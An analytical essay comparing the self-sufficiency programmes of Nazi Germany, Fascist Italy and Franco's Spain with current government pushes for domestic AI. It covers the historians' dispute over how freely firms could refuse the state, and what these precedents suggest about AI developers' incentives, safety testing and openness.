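# Fascist self-sufficiency programmes as evidence about state-directed AI development

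## What the fascist regimes meant by self-sufficiency, and why AI policy invites the comparison

Autarky is national economic self-sufficiency, or a policy that aims at it, especially in the goods a country needs for war. Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy pursued it in the 1930s and 1940s, as did Franco's Spain after the civil war of 1936–39. All three relied heavily on private companies. Bauerkämper (2022), in *Fascism and Capitalism*, compares the regimes and finds that they kept private property and the profit motive but directed both towards the rulers' aims. Governments that now want their own artificial intelligence (AI), with domestic chips, data centres and models, also have to work largely through private companies. The earlier programmes are over, and their record shows how firms behaved when a state tried to replace imports quickly.

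### Autarky and dirigisme

The rulers expected to keep some foreign trade. Mussolini (1936), in *General Plan of the New Italian Economy*, a speech to Italy's assembly of employers' and workers' delegates, conceded that complete economic autonomy was impossible for any country and might not even be desirable, but he wanted as much of it as possible in national defence. His trade minister, Felice Guarneri, said in 1938 that Italian imports and exports should both grow under autarky. The plans support these statements, which some historians have dismissed as talk. Bertilorenzi, Cerretano and Perugini point out in *Between Constraints and Opportunities* that Italian officials set targets for 65 products and did not aim to replace imports completely in any of them.

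Hitler asked for more in the secret paper now published as *Hitler’s Confidential Memo on Autarky (August 1936)*, which demanded "100 per cent self-sufficiency" wherever it was feasible. He also accepted that Germany would go on importing food and some raw materials. He wrote that the lasting solution was to extend the German people's "living space", which meant conquest. Home production was meant to sustain the country until that war and during it.

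A domestic substitute usually costs more than the import it replaces, at least at first, so a firm that follows market prices has no reason to take part in what economists call import substitution. Autarky therefore needed a second element, dirigisme, meaning state direction of investment and production in an economy where most firms stay privately owned. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, classifies economies by who owns property and, separately, by whether the state plans centrally. The Soviet Union combined public ownership with central planning. Dirigisme leaves ownership mostly private but moves a long way towards planning, and Berend (2012), in *The centrally planned economic system*, accordingly places it between the regulated market and the Soviet system.

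Synthetic petrol shows how the two elements combined. IG Farben, the dominant German chemical company, had learned to make petrol from coal, and by 1932 its Leuna plant had met the company's 1925 targets for output and cost. The fuel still could not compete with imported oil, and according to Bauerkämper the losses had reached almost $40 million. Carl Bosch, who chaired the supervisory board and opposed autarky, asked the new government for help. In December 1933 the government guaranteed the company a price and a buyer, and capped its profit in return. IG Farben kept its plant and its managers, but the state had made synthetic petrol worth producing.

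Hitler wrote in his memorandum that the economics ministry should set the national tasks and private industry should carry them out; if industry thought itself unable to, the state would do the work itself. Italy had gone further into state ownership, largely by accident. Its government had rescued failing banks and companies during the Depression, and by 1935 the holding company it founded to do so, the Istituto per la Ricostruzione Industriale (IRI), controlled firms with 42 per cent of Italy's joint-stock capital. "Privately owned" therefore describes German industry better than Italian industry.

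### Three programmes, 1934 to 1959

Germany's programme grew out of a shortage of foreign currency. The country lacked oil, rubber, cotton, fats and rich iron ore, and could buy them only with its export earnings, which had shrunk with world trade. In August 1934 Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, also became economics minister. That month, as the New Zealand Herald's *Economic Policies* (1934) reported, he complained that other countries were driving Germany towards "enforced" self-sufficiency, and suggested that artificial fibres might one day replace cotton. In September his "New Plan" extended import controls from raw materials to all goods. Currency now went first to food and materials for rearmament, so military aims shaped the controls from early on.

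Two years later the currency shortage had become acute again, and Hitler wrote his memorandum. He wanted German fuel production complete within 18 months. Rubber output stood at a few thousand tons a year, and he claimed it could already have been 70,000 or 80,000. He called the cost of home-made materials "quite irrelevant". He closed by ordering that the army be ready for deployment and the economy ready for war within four years. The Four-Year Plan began that October under Hermann Göring. Persecution was part of the plan from the start. Hitler's memorandum called for a law making all Jews liable for damage that any one of them did to the economy, and Göring used the plan to organise the expropriation of German Jews. In 1941 IG Farben established a factory at Auschwitz, and German companies "leased" concentration-camp prisoners as labour.

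In Italy the gap between needs and resources was wider. In a speech in March 1936, Mussolini said the country had no rubber, hardly any copper and too little high-grade coal, and had not yet found useful amounts of oil. Ristuccia, in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, calculates that Italy imported about 93 per cent of both its coal and its crude oil in 1935. The government had introduced exchange controls in December 1934, after gold had drained abroad to pay for imports. In October 1935 it invaded Ethiopia, and the League of Nations responded with sanctions. From 18 November 1935, these banned loans to Italy, purchases of Italian goods, and sales to Italy of arms and certain war materials, but not sales of coal or oil. The sanctions barely affected the fighting, and on 4 July 1936 the League decided to end them.

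The autarky drive outlived the sanctions. Between spring 1936 and autumn 1937, Italian committees in which big companies had dominant influence drew up production targets for 1941. Bertilorenzi and colleagues argue that the trade deficit influenced this planning more than military strategy did. Their argument is strong on timing, since exchange controls came almost a year before the sanctions, but weaker on purpose, because Mussolini told the delegates that his plan rested on "the inevitability of war".

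Self-sufficiency figures can easily mislead, as Italy's coal supply shows. On Ristuccia's numbers, the share mined at home rose from 6.8 per cent in 1935 to 15.3 per cent in 1936, but much of that rise came from a fall in imports, from 13.5 to 8.7 million tonnes. Italian mines added only about 0.6 million tonnes, which would have lifted the share to roughly 10.4 per cent if imports had held steady. The regime opened new pits in Sardinia and built a model town, Carbonia, beside one of them. *Coal and Mines in the Era of Fascist Ventennio in Italy* (2024) records that this pit produced 500,000 tons in 1940, less than a twentieth of what Italy had imported in 1935.

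Spain was the last of the fascist regimes to adopt autarky and kept it the longest. When the civil war ended in 1939, the country was short of food, raw materials, fuel and the money to import them. The Second World War then cut off many supplies, and the Allies limited Spain's oil to stop it from helping Germany and Italy. Some motorists ran their cars on gas from burning wood, one of the substitutes described in *Gasna Wood-based Gas* (Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War). After 1945 an international boycott kept the country isolated. Franco's self-sufficiency was therefore partly a choice and partly a response to conditions that others imposed, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the policy itself did. In 1941 his government founded a state holding company modelled on Italy's IRI. Spain's main economic indicators did not regain their 1936 levels until 1952. Growth picked up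 in the 1950s, but Martínez-Ruiz and Pons's *1959* (2020) describes it as "autarkic growth" that left serious imbalances. The Stabilization Plan of 1959 loosened the state's controls and ended the policy.

### The instruments

Germany assembled the fullest set of tools. Italian planners used several of them, but had few means of compelling a firm to invest.

- Import licences: a firm could buy abroad only with a state permit, so officials decided which foreign goods entered the country.
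- Rationing of materials: state offices allotted steel, rubber, machinery and labour among firms, and a company with money but no allotment could not build.
- Price fixing: the state set what firms could charge. The Italian government, for instance, kept oil dear so that people would use less of it.
- Guaranteed loans: the state lent money itself, or promised to repay the lender if the firm could not. The German treasury lent to five new regional makers of artificial fibre.
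- Purchase guarantees: the state promised to buy a product, or to make up its price to an agreed minimum, if the market did not. IG Farben's petrol contract of 1933 was one.
- State-founded competitors: when the steelmakers of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, refused to smelt low-grade German ore, Göring set up a state steel company to do it and made them take a minority stake.
- Threats of seizure: in September 1937 Hitler said publicly that the state would take full control of business if private firms failed to carry out the Four-Year Plan.

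The tools reinforced one another. A purchase guarantee is more attractive to a firm that cannot get materials for anything else, and a threat of seizure is easier to believe once the state has founded a rival. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, calls the result a "carrot-and-stick" economy. Historians disagree, however, about how freely a company could refuse the state, and Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, put far more weight on freedom of contract.

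### From rubber to chips

The word "autarky" returned to political commentary in 2025. After the United States announced its "liberation day" tariffs that April, Jacobin's *How National Self-Sufficiency Became a Goal of the Right* traced American economic nationalism to nineteenth-century German nationalists and the fascist leaders of the 1930s, and suggested that a new age of autarky might have begun. Writers on AI now use the term too, mostly to warn against the policy. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) points to China, which has favoured domestic content since 2015 and has invested very large sums in chipmaking through a state fund. Chinese firms remain several generations behind in advanced lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The Forum concludes that autarky would be a "strategic dead end" for middle-sized powers. The Tony Blair Institute likewise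 calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible.

Few governments aim for anything so complete. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions "rather than literal autarky". Guarneri drew much the same distinction in 1938, so the present is closer to the 1930s than it may seem. Rhetoric also exaggerates domestic production now, as it did at Carbonia. Fortune (2025) describes how Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, popularised the name "AI factories" for national data centres whose equipment is largely foreign. The two cases are alike in their economic instruments and the problem those instruments address. Using such instruments does not make a government fascist, since democracies have often licensed imports and guaranteed purchases.

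Such instruments matter for AI because they would change the conduct of the companies that build it, in three respects. One is developer incentives, meaning what a company gains or loses by choosing one course over another. If a ministry promises to buy computing services from any developer that trains its models on domestic chips, developers have a reason to accept slower chips and less reason to care what other customers want. The petrol contract of 1933 changed IG Farben's incentives in the same way.

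Safety investment is the money, time and staff that a developer devotes to preventing harm, including any output it gives up for that purpose. A company that holds back a finished model for a month, to test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, is investing in safety. A state deadline makes that delay harder to justify. Hitler applied an extreme form of this pressure in his memorandum, where he classed the objection that the methods for making synthetic rubber were not yet settled among the "excuses" that had to stop. His order is evidence of what the state demanded, but only accident and health records can show whether workers or users were harmed as a result.

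Openness is the sharing of research, methods, model weights and incident reports with outsiders, at home and abroad. A developer may, for example, release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government seeking self-sufficiency might forbid the release to keep the model from rivals, or encourage it to win users abroad, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether the policy would increase or reduce openness. A country can also pursue home production while still learning from abroad. *Coal and Mines in the Era of Fascist Ventennio in Italy* uses the Sardinian mining company's archive to show that the company was collecting reports on foreign machinery and methods while Fascist propaganda celebrated Italian engineering.

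So far, the comparison between fascist autarky and AI policy appears mainly in essays and commentary, and a search found no systematic study of it. The nearest work, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), uses a different precedent, the role of American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Its main concern is that private technology suppliers will define sovereignty on their own terms. Evidence on the fascist precedent has to come from economic historians, who were not writing about AI, and from observation of AI developers today.

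A precedent can prove that a state can redirect private firms by certain means and that particular effects can follow under known conditions. But it cannot show how likely those effects are elsewhere, especially when there are only three cases, all of them dictatorships. Even those three may not form a single group. *Economic dirigisme in authoritarian–fascist regimes* (Berend, 2006) quotes the economic historian Alan Milward, who expected in 1977 that the differences between German and Italian policy would come to look more important than the similarities.

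## Company archives: how far firms could refuse the state

Until the mid-1990s most large German companies kept their archives closed. Historians of the Nazi economy relied largely on documents from the Nuremberg trials and on businessmen's own postwar accounts, given when a defendant had good reason to claim that the state had left him no choice. Then Degussa, Krupp, Deutsche Bank and dozens of other companies opened their files to historians. Scholars have since argued over how far a firm could refuse what the state wanted. If firms could refuse safely, guaranteed profits explain why they cooperated, and a democracy could get much the same cooperation by paying for it. If refusal was dangerous, a government with weaker powers might get much less for its money.

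On an older view, firms could not refuse the state because their owners no longer decided anything. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises described the Nazi economy as socialism in the outward form of capitalism: owners remained owners in name, while the state told them what to make and at what price to sell it. His followers still argue this way. Mises Wire, the online magazine of the Mises Institute, quotes a remark from May 1937 in which Hitler repeated the warning of his memorandum, saying of whatever industry claimed it could not do, "I will take that over myself". The remark is good evidence that ownership was conditional but weak evidence that owners decided nothing, since Hitler added that he was very glad when industry took on the job and spared him the trouble.

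### The case for freedom of contract

In their 2006 article, Buchheim and Scherner, economic historians at the University of Mannheim, dispute the idea that private property had become a formality. They argue that firms could still draw up their own production and investment plans despite rationing and licensing. Even in war-related projects, they hold, the state generally respected freedom of contract, offering firms several kinds of contract to choose from.

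The contracts differed mainly in who carried the risk. Under a profitability guarantee, the company built and owned the plant and the state guaranteed it a return, much as it had done for IG Farben's petrol in 1933. Under a lease, the state paid for and owned the plant, and a private firm ran it. Under other contracts, the state gave the firm a grant or a premium on output, or agreed to share any losses. A company would want to own the plant if it expected its product to sell after rearmament, but would rather lease if it expected the market to vanish. Buchheim and Scherner therefore treat the choice of contract as evidence of what managers expected, and they conclude that managers were still planning for an ordinary peacetime market.

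Economists would call the relationship between the state and these firms a principal–agent relationship. The principal, here the state, wants a job done but knows less about it than the agent, so it offers terms that make the job worth taking. This also explains why a dictatorship would bargain. According to Buchheim and Scherner, one of the regime's motives was its belief that private property gave people an incentive to be efficient. An owner who keeps part of any saving will look for savings, and the state gets its petrol or rubber more cheaply.

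The regime even sold companies it could have kept. Earlier governments had bought into banks and heavy industry during the Depression, and Bel's *Against the mainstream* traces how the Nazi government later sold many of these holdings. In 1936 it sold a block of shares in United Steelworks, the country's biggest steel group, for about 100 million Reichsmarks, and in 1936–37 it sold Dresdner Bank shares for 141 million. Bel attributes the policy to the government's need for money and wish for political support, and finds no ideological commitment behind it. The sales are evidence that the regime did not want to own industry for its own sake. They are weaker evidence of how freely the buyers could act, because a 1934 banking law gave the government tight control over banks regardless of who owned them.

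### Hayes on fear and precedent

Hayes, an American historian who had written histories of IG Farben and Degussa, replied in a lecture in Washington in October 2008. He agreed that the regime preferred incentives to coercion. But it had coerced well-known companies several times, and he argued that the rest of industry had noticed.

In 1933 the German state forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers. The next year it wanted a new company to make petrol from brown coal, but the firms that were to pay for it held back. Schacht compelled them by decree to fund the venture, Braunkohle-Benzin AG (Brabag), when nobody could tell whether the investment would be profitable.

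A larger confrontation followed in 1937 over the Ruhr steelmakers' refusal to smelt ore from Salzgitter, in northern Germany. The ore contained so much silica that smelting it would push costs above world prices. In *Economic Rationality and State-Owned Companies in Nazi Germany*, Donges attributes the refusal to excessive risk. Göring had the steelmakers' conversations bugged and threatened to use the laws against economic sabotage on anyone who opposed him. He then took the ore fields by decree, with compensation, and founded the state-owned Hermann-Göring-Werke to exploit them. The Ruhr steelmakers had been the most powerful business lobby in the Weimar Republic, so smaller companies could hardly have expected to resist more successfully.

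By 1941 threats had become almost unnecessary. The government set up Kontinentale Öl to exploit the oil of conquered Eastern Europe and reserved control of it for state representatives. The private companies it asked for capital paid without resistance. Hayes argues that the regime seldom coerced large firms openly after 1938 because the change from decree to threat to easy compliance had taught both sides what would happen if a firm refused. The oil venture is an imperfect example because, as he notes, the companies also wanted a share of the spoils.

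His best evidence that executives took the threats seriously is a memorandum of 20 October 1938. Seven industrialists had met in the office of Ernst Poensgen, the chairman of United Steelworks. Wilhelm Zangen, head of the national organisation of industry, told them that Göring was demanding an extra billion Reichsmarks in export earnings in the coming year. If industry fell short, Göring would appoint a commissioner to direct the economy, with power to seize whole sectors. The memorandum is unsigned, but Poensgen probably wrote it. He expected the state to expropriate firms if it found industry's performance unsatisfactory, and thought that business "never has been in such danger as today".

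The author was writing for a small circle of colleagues rather than a court, so he had little reason to exaggerate his helplessness. But his industry had lost its ore fields the year before and was now quarrelling with the government over coal. Other industries may have been calmer. The threat was at least partly real. In 1939 the government appointed a coal commissioner, Paul Walter, with authority over output and distribution. He proved so incompetent that mine owners had a second reason to cooperate: to avoid another commissioner like him.

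### The favoured rival and the Auschwitz plant

In Hayes's account, managers most feared that a more cooperative firm, or a new one with state backing, would take their markets or specialised knowledge, and they worried less about nationalisation. They had seen this happen in the production of staple fibre, a cotton substitute made from wood pulp. When the two leading producers would not expand as fast as the government wanted, the government encouraged spinning mills and others to set up rival plants and protected these new producers (Scherner and Spoerer, 2022, *Infant company protection in the German semi-synthetic fibre industry*).

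The same fear appears in a letter that IG Farben's chairman received in October 1940 about a government plan to expand aluminium production in occupied Norway. The writer warned that if the company stayed out, the Hermann-Göring-Werke might go in, and would then surely move into magnesium too. The writer also recalled that after the First World War the state had acquired the largest aluminium works, leaving IG Farben with a fifth of production. Similarly, when the regime was driving Jewish owners out of business in 1937–38, bankers suspected that the state would create its own agency to handle the takeovers, which made them more eager to finance these themselves.

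Hayes gives a similar explanation for why IG Farben agreed to build at Auschwitz. The company was willing to make synthetic rubber because it expected long-term profits, but he sees no reason to believe that, without state pressure, it would have built as fast as the state demanded or where the state insisted. Its leaders agreed because they thought refusing would endanger a monopoly they had won through research and enlarged with state help. Degussa agreed for the same reason to build a plant at Gleiwitz, also in Upper Silesia, to make carbon black, the soot that strengthens tyres.

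This claim concerns what the companies would have done under a different government, so documents can support it but never settle it. Nor does it excuse the companies. IG Farben's leaders accepted the site to protect a commercial position, and the company later exploited prisoners from the concentration camp there.

### Projects the state blocked

Historians who look only at the projects the state wanted can count how many firms signed and how many declined. Hayes also asked which projects companies wanted and the state prevented, and this part of his reply is the hardest to answer.

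In 1939 Degussa, a chemicals and precious-metals company in Frankfurt, had three priorities, all of which made commercial sense. It wanted a new plant for metallic sodium, one of its traditional products and an ingredient in synthetic fuel and rubber. It wanted another plant for hydrogen peroxide, of which it was then Germany's leading producer. It also planned a large Central Works to bring its scattered, outdated factories together on one modern site.

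Early in 1939 Johannes Eckell, the Berlin official responsible for the chemical industry and a former employee of IG Farben, refused Degussa building permits and materials for its sodium and hydrogen peroxide plants. He relented only in March and September 1942, too late for the company to finish either plant before the end of the war. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben. In hydrogen peroxide it had fallen behind state-founded plants and the firms of Albert Pietzsch, who was also president of the national chamber of business. Eckell had favored all of these competitors in his allocations.

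The authorities let Degussa spend its own money on the Central Works but withheld support, since they did not consider the project vital to the war. The company revived the plan in 1942 by adding a unit to make formaldehyde for military use. The unit opened in late 1943, but Degussa had finished no other part of the factory when the Soviet army arrived in March 1945.

The war made these delays worse, but it cannot have caused the refusals of early 1939. Even a company with money could not spend it freely, because the state had capped dividends and controlled the allotment of steel, machinery and labour needed to build. These limits made an approved project with state finance far more attractive than it would have been in an open market. Hayes argues that historians cannot understand why firms accepted the state's offers unless they also know what the state would not let them do.

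### The cash crisis of 1938–39

The state also influenced decisions inside firms. In 1938–39 Degussa and IG Farben were both spending so much on new plant, mostly for self-sufficiency and armaments, that they seemed likely to use up their reserves. The chairmen, Hermann Schmitz at IG Farben and Ernst Busemann at Degussa, each announced spending cuts but could not enforce them.

According to Hayes, division heads obstructed their own chairmen. Several had come to care more about expanding their operations with state support than about the company's overall finances. A division head whose product a ministry or the army wanted could ally himself with that customer, and together they often defeated the chairman. Degussa had the same trouble for longer with the Auergesellschaft, a wholly owned subsidiary. From 1938 to 1945 it failed to control the subsidiary's spending and debts because the Defence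 Ministry, which the subsidiary supplied, backed its managers.

Hayes had earlier called firms in this position "quasi-public", and he left other scholars to decide whether the label fits. He also conceded that researchers had documented the pattern in only a few companies. But even these few cases weaken the contract-based account's assumption that each firm is one decision-maker with one view of its interests, since some of the people who accepted the state's terms at Degussa and IG Farben were working against their own chairmen.

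### The response, and what remains in dispute

The German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)* printed the lecture with a response by Buchheim and Scherner and a rejoinder by Hayes. Buchheim and Scherner denied that the state controlled every factor of production. They argued that firms could still choose among customers and hoard materials, and earned enough to invest without subsidies. Many smaller companies, they said, had refused the state without suffering for it, and businessmen had mostly not taken Göring's threats seriously. They saw the Hermann-Göring-Werke and Volkswagen as emergency solutions that the regime had not wanted, and took its sales of bank and steel shares as confirmation. They added that democracies compel businesses too, citing a 1952 West German law that made companies help finance investment in basic industries.

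The point about customers and hoarding is a fair correction to any picture of total control, but it did not hold everywhere. Well before the war, the state told users of gold and silver where to buy, at what price and for what purpose, down to the gram. The comparison with 1952 is weaker, because West German companies could challenge that law in the constitutional court, and some did, while a steel executive who resisted Göring in 1937 faced a charge of sabotage.

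The two sides sometimes read the same documents in opposite ways. In 1936 Degussa joined Germany's big tyre makers in a new carbon black company and contributed its patents. Hayes's history of the firm presents this as compulsion, because Degussa would have preferred to expand slowly and on its own. Buchheim used Hayes's evidence to argue that Degussa had joined willingly, because it wanted the market, the state covered its financial risk, and a joint venture with the tyre makers removed possible competitors.

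Hayes and Buchheim disagree partly because they define compulsion differently. Hayes asked whether a firm would have made the same decision without the state's measures, while Buchheim reserved the word for physical force or unmistakable duress. Buchheim also wanted to know what kind of economic system Germany had and how firms behaved on average, and most firms never faced expropriation. Hayes studied a few large companies, for which one seizure could serve as a warning to the rest. He allowed in his lecture that the rival account might have some value for smaller enterprises. His evidence is better for companies the size of IG Farben because it includes private expressions of fear and a record of refused permits, which a history based on investment contracts would miss.

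Hayes's *Profits & Persecution* (2025) is a short synthesis covering about 120 of the largest companies. According to Priemel's 2026 review, Hayes attributes executives' participation in the regime's crimes to both self-interest and force of circumstance. Hayes writes that preparations for war caused "remarkably little friction" between business and the state. Priemel was surprised that the book omits the work of Buchheim and Scherner's school, because he considers the school's results compatible with Hayes's.

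In his *Introduction* (2020) to a journal issue on the subject, Banken describes a broad consensus that the state controlled firms more by changing the conditions of business than by direct coercion. It succeeded especially where it offered economic incentives and left companies some choice. Both sides of the dispute accept that firms responded to guaranteed profits and feared falling behind competitors. Buchheim and Scherner count a decision made out of that fear as voluntary, while Hayes attributes it to state power because the state could choose which competitor to favour.

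Companies still had enough freedom to behave quite differently from one another. Gutehoffnungshütte, an engineering and steel group under Paul Reusch, took over only a few Jewish businesses, and at fair prices. Friedrich Flick's industrial group took over Jewish businesses at every opportunity. But the regime forced Reusch out of his company's management during the war because of his independence.

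### Italy: ownership without much planning

The Italian state owned much of the industry it wanted to influence, because the banks it had rescued held large blocks of industrial shares. These shares passed to IRI, a state holding company founded in 1933, but the companies remained joint-stock firms with their own boards and accounts, often with private minority shareholders. Alberto Beneduce, a financier and former reformist socialist, ran IRI largely as a business. In 1937 the government made IRI permanent and gave it tasks in the autarky and rearmament programmes.

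As the owner of IRI's steelworks, the Italian government could appoint their directors and approve their investments, so it did not need to threaten them with seizure. Any refusal became a matter between ministers and managers within the public sector. But the government had this control over whichever firms the banks had owned, whether or not autarky required them.

Fascist propaganda promoted the "corporations" much more heavily. These were official bodies, one for each branch of the economy, in which employers, delegates of the Fascist unions and civil servants sat together. The government set up 22 of them in 1934 with formal powers to regulate production, but they mostly gave advice. Ministries, cartels and the employers' confederation settled the important questions. A 1933 law required state permission for new industrial plants, and established firms could use it to keep newcomers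 out.

Large private companies in Italy had less reason to refuse the state because they had helped to set its autarky targets. German industry suffered when the state backed a rival, but the Italian state often helped established companies against theirs. A self-sufficiency programme can work either way, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which from its official institutions.

### Chips, power and permits

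A frontier developer, a company or institute that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time, needs advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and permission to build data centres. Suppose a government allots all three and asks two developers to adapt a model for military use by a fixed date. The first agrees. The second declines because it wants four more months to test whether the model can be trusted with the task. The government does not punish the second developer, but it sends the next allotment of chips to the first.

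The second developer was free to refuse by Buchheim and Scherner's standard, but by Hayes's the state had already set the consequences of refusal, and every other developer now knew them. Such pressure is therefore better measured by who received chips, grid connections and permits, and how long the others waited. Signed and rejected contracts would understate it, as they do for Degussa.

Neither side in the German dispute was studying safety, so applying their findings to safety investment is an inference. What the firms gave up offers some support for it. On Hayes's account, IG Farben and Degussa wanted to make the products in question but yielded on speed and location. An AI developer would also feel pressure on speed, and the easiest way to meet a deadline is to shorten the tests before release. A developer that valued the tests might still shorten them if it believed that a favoured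 rival was about to skip them.

The cash crisis also suggests that a chief executive who has promised caution may not be able to keep the promise if one division's main customer is a defence ministry. That division can tell the ministry that the company's safety reviewers are causing the delay, and the ministry can then press the chief executive. Schmitz and Busemann lost control over spending in roughly this way. It is unknown whether a safety rule would hold up better than a budget did, but one that an outside regulator also enforces probably would, since an internal alliance could not set it aside.

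The Nazi state also depended on companies. It offered IG Farben a guaranteed price because it needed the knowledge of the firm's chemists and engineers. An AI developer with skills that the state cannot easily replace could ask for testing time as a condition of its contract, and might get it. German companies used their bargaining power mainly to shift financial risk to the state and to protect their markets. They could not credibly threaten to move abroad, because currency controls prevented it. An AI developer that can relocate has more bargaining power, unless export controls keep its chips, models or staff at home.

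### What the surviving files leave out

The archives over-represent companies that survived. The regime took thousands of businesses from Jewish owners, as well as the trade unions' companies and hundreds of newspaper and book publishers. Few of these firms survived long enough for historians to see their files. Any estimate of business freedom based on the records of Degussa, Krupp or Deutsche Bank therefore leaves out the owners who had no freedom at all. Even an early ally of the regime could lose his property. Fritz Thyssen, who held the leading position in United Steelworks, had backed the Nazi Party before it came to power, but the state later confiscated his stake.

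Historians still know rather little about medium-sized firms, service companies, consumer-goods makers, and state- and party-owned enterprises. Companies commissioned many of the large corporate histories, which could bias them, but most are frank about the companies' crimes, and independent studies have broadly confirmed their findings.

Motives are harder to establish from company archives. In July 1940 Hermann Schlosser, who chaired Degussa's managing board, warned his colleagues that if private firms expanded too slowly, the danger of "a state-imposed system" would grow. Hayes cites the warning as proof of fear. It was also a useful way to persuade his colleagues to expand, and the minutes cannot show whether fear or persuasion mattered more to him. Some decisions left no record. A manager who expected Eckell to refuse a permit might never have drawn up the plan, so the file would contain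 no refusal.

Banken, in *The Room for Maneuver for Firms in the Third Reich*, accepts that case studies will never establish exactly how much freedom firms had, but sees no other sound method. For AI, the cases missing from company records would be tests nobody proposed and releases nobody thought of delaying. Researchers could find some of these by interviewing staff while they still remember, which historians of the 1930s can no longer do.

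## Two synthetic rubber programmes compared: contracts, costs and shared patents

Company files reveal what managers wanted and feared, but a comparison between countries can be better evidence of what they would have done on different terms. In the Second World War, both Germany and the United States built a large industry for Buna S, a synthetic rubber made of about 70 per cent butadiene and 30 per cent styrene. Both wanted it for tyres, to replace natural rubber from Southeast Asian plantations. The economic historian Jochen Streb (2003) compared the two programmes in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* to find out how a government's terms of purchase affect what firms do. He chose them because the product, technology and need were much the same, while the contracts and patent rules differed.

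Both programmes used the same chemistry, which the Americans got from IG Farben through a pre-war exchange of patents with Standard Oil of New Jersey. Germany started earlier, and IG Farben began building its first large Buna plant, at Schkopau in central Germany, in 1936. The United States used 53 per cent of the world's natural rubber in 1939, but its government had no plan for a synthetic rubber industry until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and then overran the rubber plantations. It had to build a much larger industry than Germany's in much less time.

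The two programmes also used different raw materials. Soentgen (2015), in *Ein deutscher Stoff*, a history of synthetic rubber in Germany, explains that German chemists made butadiene from coal and lime because no foreign power could cut off the supply. The Americans could use oil, which was cheaper. Streb (2004), in *Der transatlantische Wissenstransfer auf dem Gebiet der Synthesekautschukforschung in Krieg und Frieden*, finds that Schkopau's rubber cost about 3.5 cents a pound more than American rubber in the first year of mass production and about 11 cents more in the sixth. These figures use an official exchange rate that overvalued the German currency, so comparing how costs changed within each country is safer than comparing cost levels between them.

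### Why IG Farben waited

The profitability of synthetic rubber depended on the price of natural rubber. In the mid-1920s, after Britain restricted exports from its colonies, that price reached 72.5 cents a pound, and IG Farben resumed the rubber research that one of its predecessors had abandoned. It had developed Buna S by 1929 and Buna N by 1930, but by 1932 the price of natural rubber had fallen to 3.4 cents a pound. The following year the German army showed interest in synthetic tyres, and IG Farben increased its research spending but still refused to build a plant.

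The poor market cannot fully explain this, because synthetic petrol was just as exposed to a change of government policy, and IG Farben still signed its petrol contract in December 1933. Streb thinks the company feared lock-in. Once a firm has built its plant and organised its research around one version of a product, switching is slow and expensive, and a competitor that waited may by then be making something better.

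IG Farben had three candidates for a synthetic tyre rubber. Duprene, from the American company Du Pont, was cheaper to make but too weak for tyres. Buna N looked promising until 1935, when tests showed that tyres would need a blend of synthetic and natural rubber, and nobody knew how to blend Buna N with natural rubber. Buna S could be blended, but it was too hard for tyre makers' existing machines. The company's managers probably wanted to keep looking for a fourth option, but under pressure from the state they committed to Buna S.

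The choice of Buna S turned out to be right, perhaps by luck. When IG Farben signed its contract with the state in 1937, nobody had yet found a way to make the rubber soft enough for tyre production. The company found a heat treatment that did so, and Buna S is still the most important synthetic rubber in the world, according to Soentgen, although it never suited the heavily loaded tyres of trucks and aircraft. AI developers would run a similar risk if a government made them commit early to one domestic chip design, because they would have to adapt their software to it and could not cheaply move to a better chip later.

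### The German and American terms

The 1937 contract provided for a plant at Schkopau able to make 24,000 tonnes a year. IG Farben paid for about half of it and borrowed the other half from the state at 5 per cent interest. The company was supposed to sell the rubber to tyre makers, but the state promised to buy the whole year's output, up to 30,000 tonnes, if they would not.

The state also guaranteed a price that covered production costs, including depreciation and interest on the capital. The state and IG Farben were to reset this price every six months from the plant's accounts. The state made up any shortfall between the guaranteed price and what the tyre makers paid, and IG Farben handed over any surplus.

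The 1937 contract with IG Farben was essentially a cost-plus contract, which repays a producer's actual costs and adds a fee. This arrangement suits a government that does not know what a product should cost, because the producer cannot get a higher price by exaggerating its costs beforehand. But the producer also gains nothing by lowering its costs later, so the contract let IG Farben keep 10 per cent of any saving that came from its own measures.

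IG Farben no longer asked for guarantees when it built its later plants. Tyre makers could now use Buna S, and import duties and currency controls kept most natural rubber out of Germany. But a state price commissioner controlled the price of Buna, lowering it from 4 Reichsmarks a kilogram in 1937 to 3 in 1938 and 2.30 from 1940. Streb regards this as a fixed-price contract in practice, because the price is set in advance and the producer keeps whatever it saves.

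American companies were unwilling to risk any of their own money on Buna S. The government paid for 15 plants and leased them to seven rubber companies for a dollar a year each. The four biggest tyre makers ran three plants apiece. The companies made the rubber for a state agency, the Rubber Reserve Company, which bore the commercial risk and kept a bank account for each operator to draw on as costs arose, including those of research and training new workers.

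The operators earned a fee on each pound of rubber, which started at 0.9 cents, or about 2.5 per cent of the average cost of production in 1943, and fell in steps to 0.3 cents as a year's output grew. They could therefore always increase their profit by making more rubber, but not by cutting production costs.

### What a saving was worth

Between 1939 and 1940 the cost of making 100 kilograms of Buna S at Schkopau fell from 216 to 164 Reichsmarks, a saving of 52. Under a pure cost-plus contract the firm would have gained nothing, because the state would have repaid it 52 marks less. With the 10 per cent bonus it would have gained 5.20 marks if the whole saving came from its own measures. At a fixed price it would have kept all 52.

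Schkopau made about 35,000 tonnes in 1940. On that output, the firm would have gained nothing from the saving under cost-plus, about 1.8 million marks with the bonus and about 18.2 million at a fixed price. If the saving required reorganising the plant or quarrelling with a supplier, a fixed price would have given a manager ten times the financial incentive that the bonus did.

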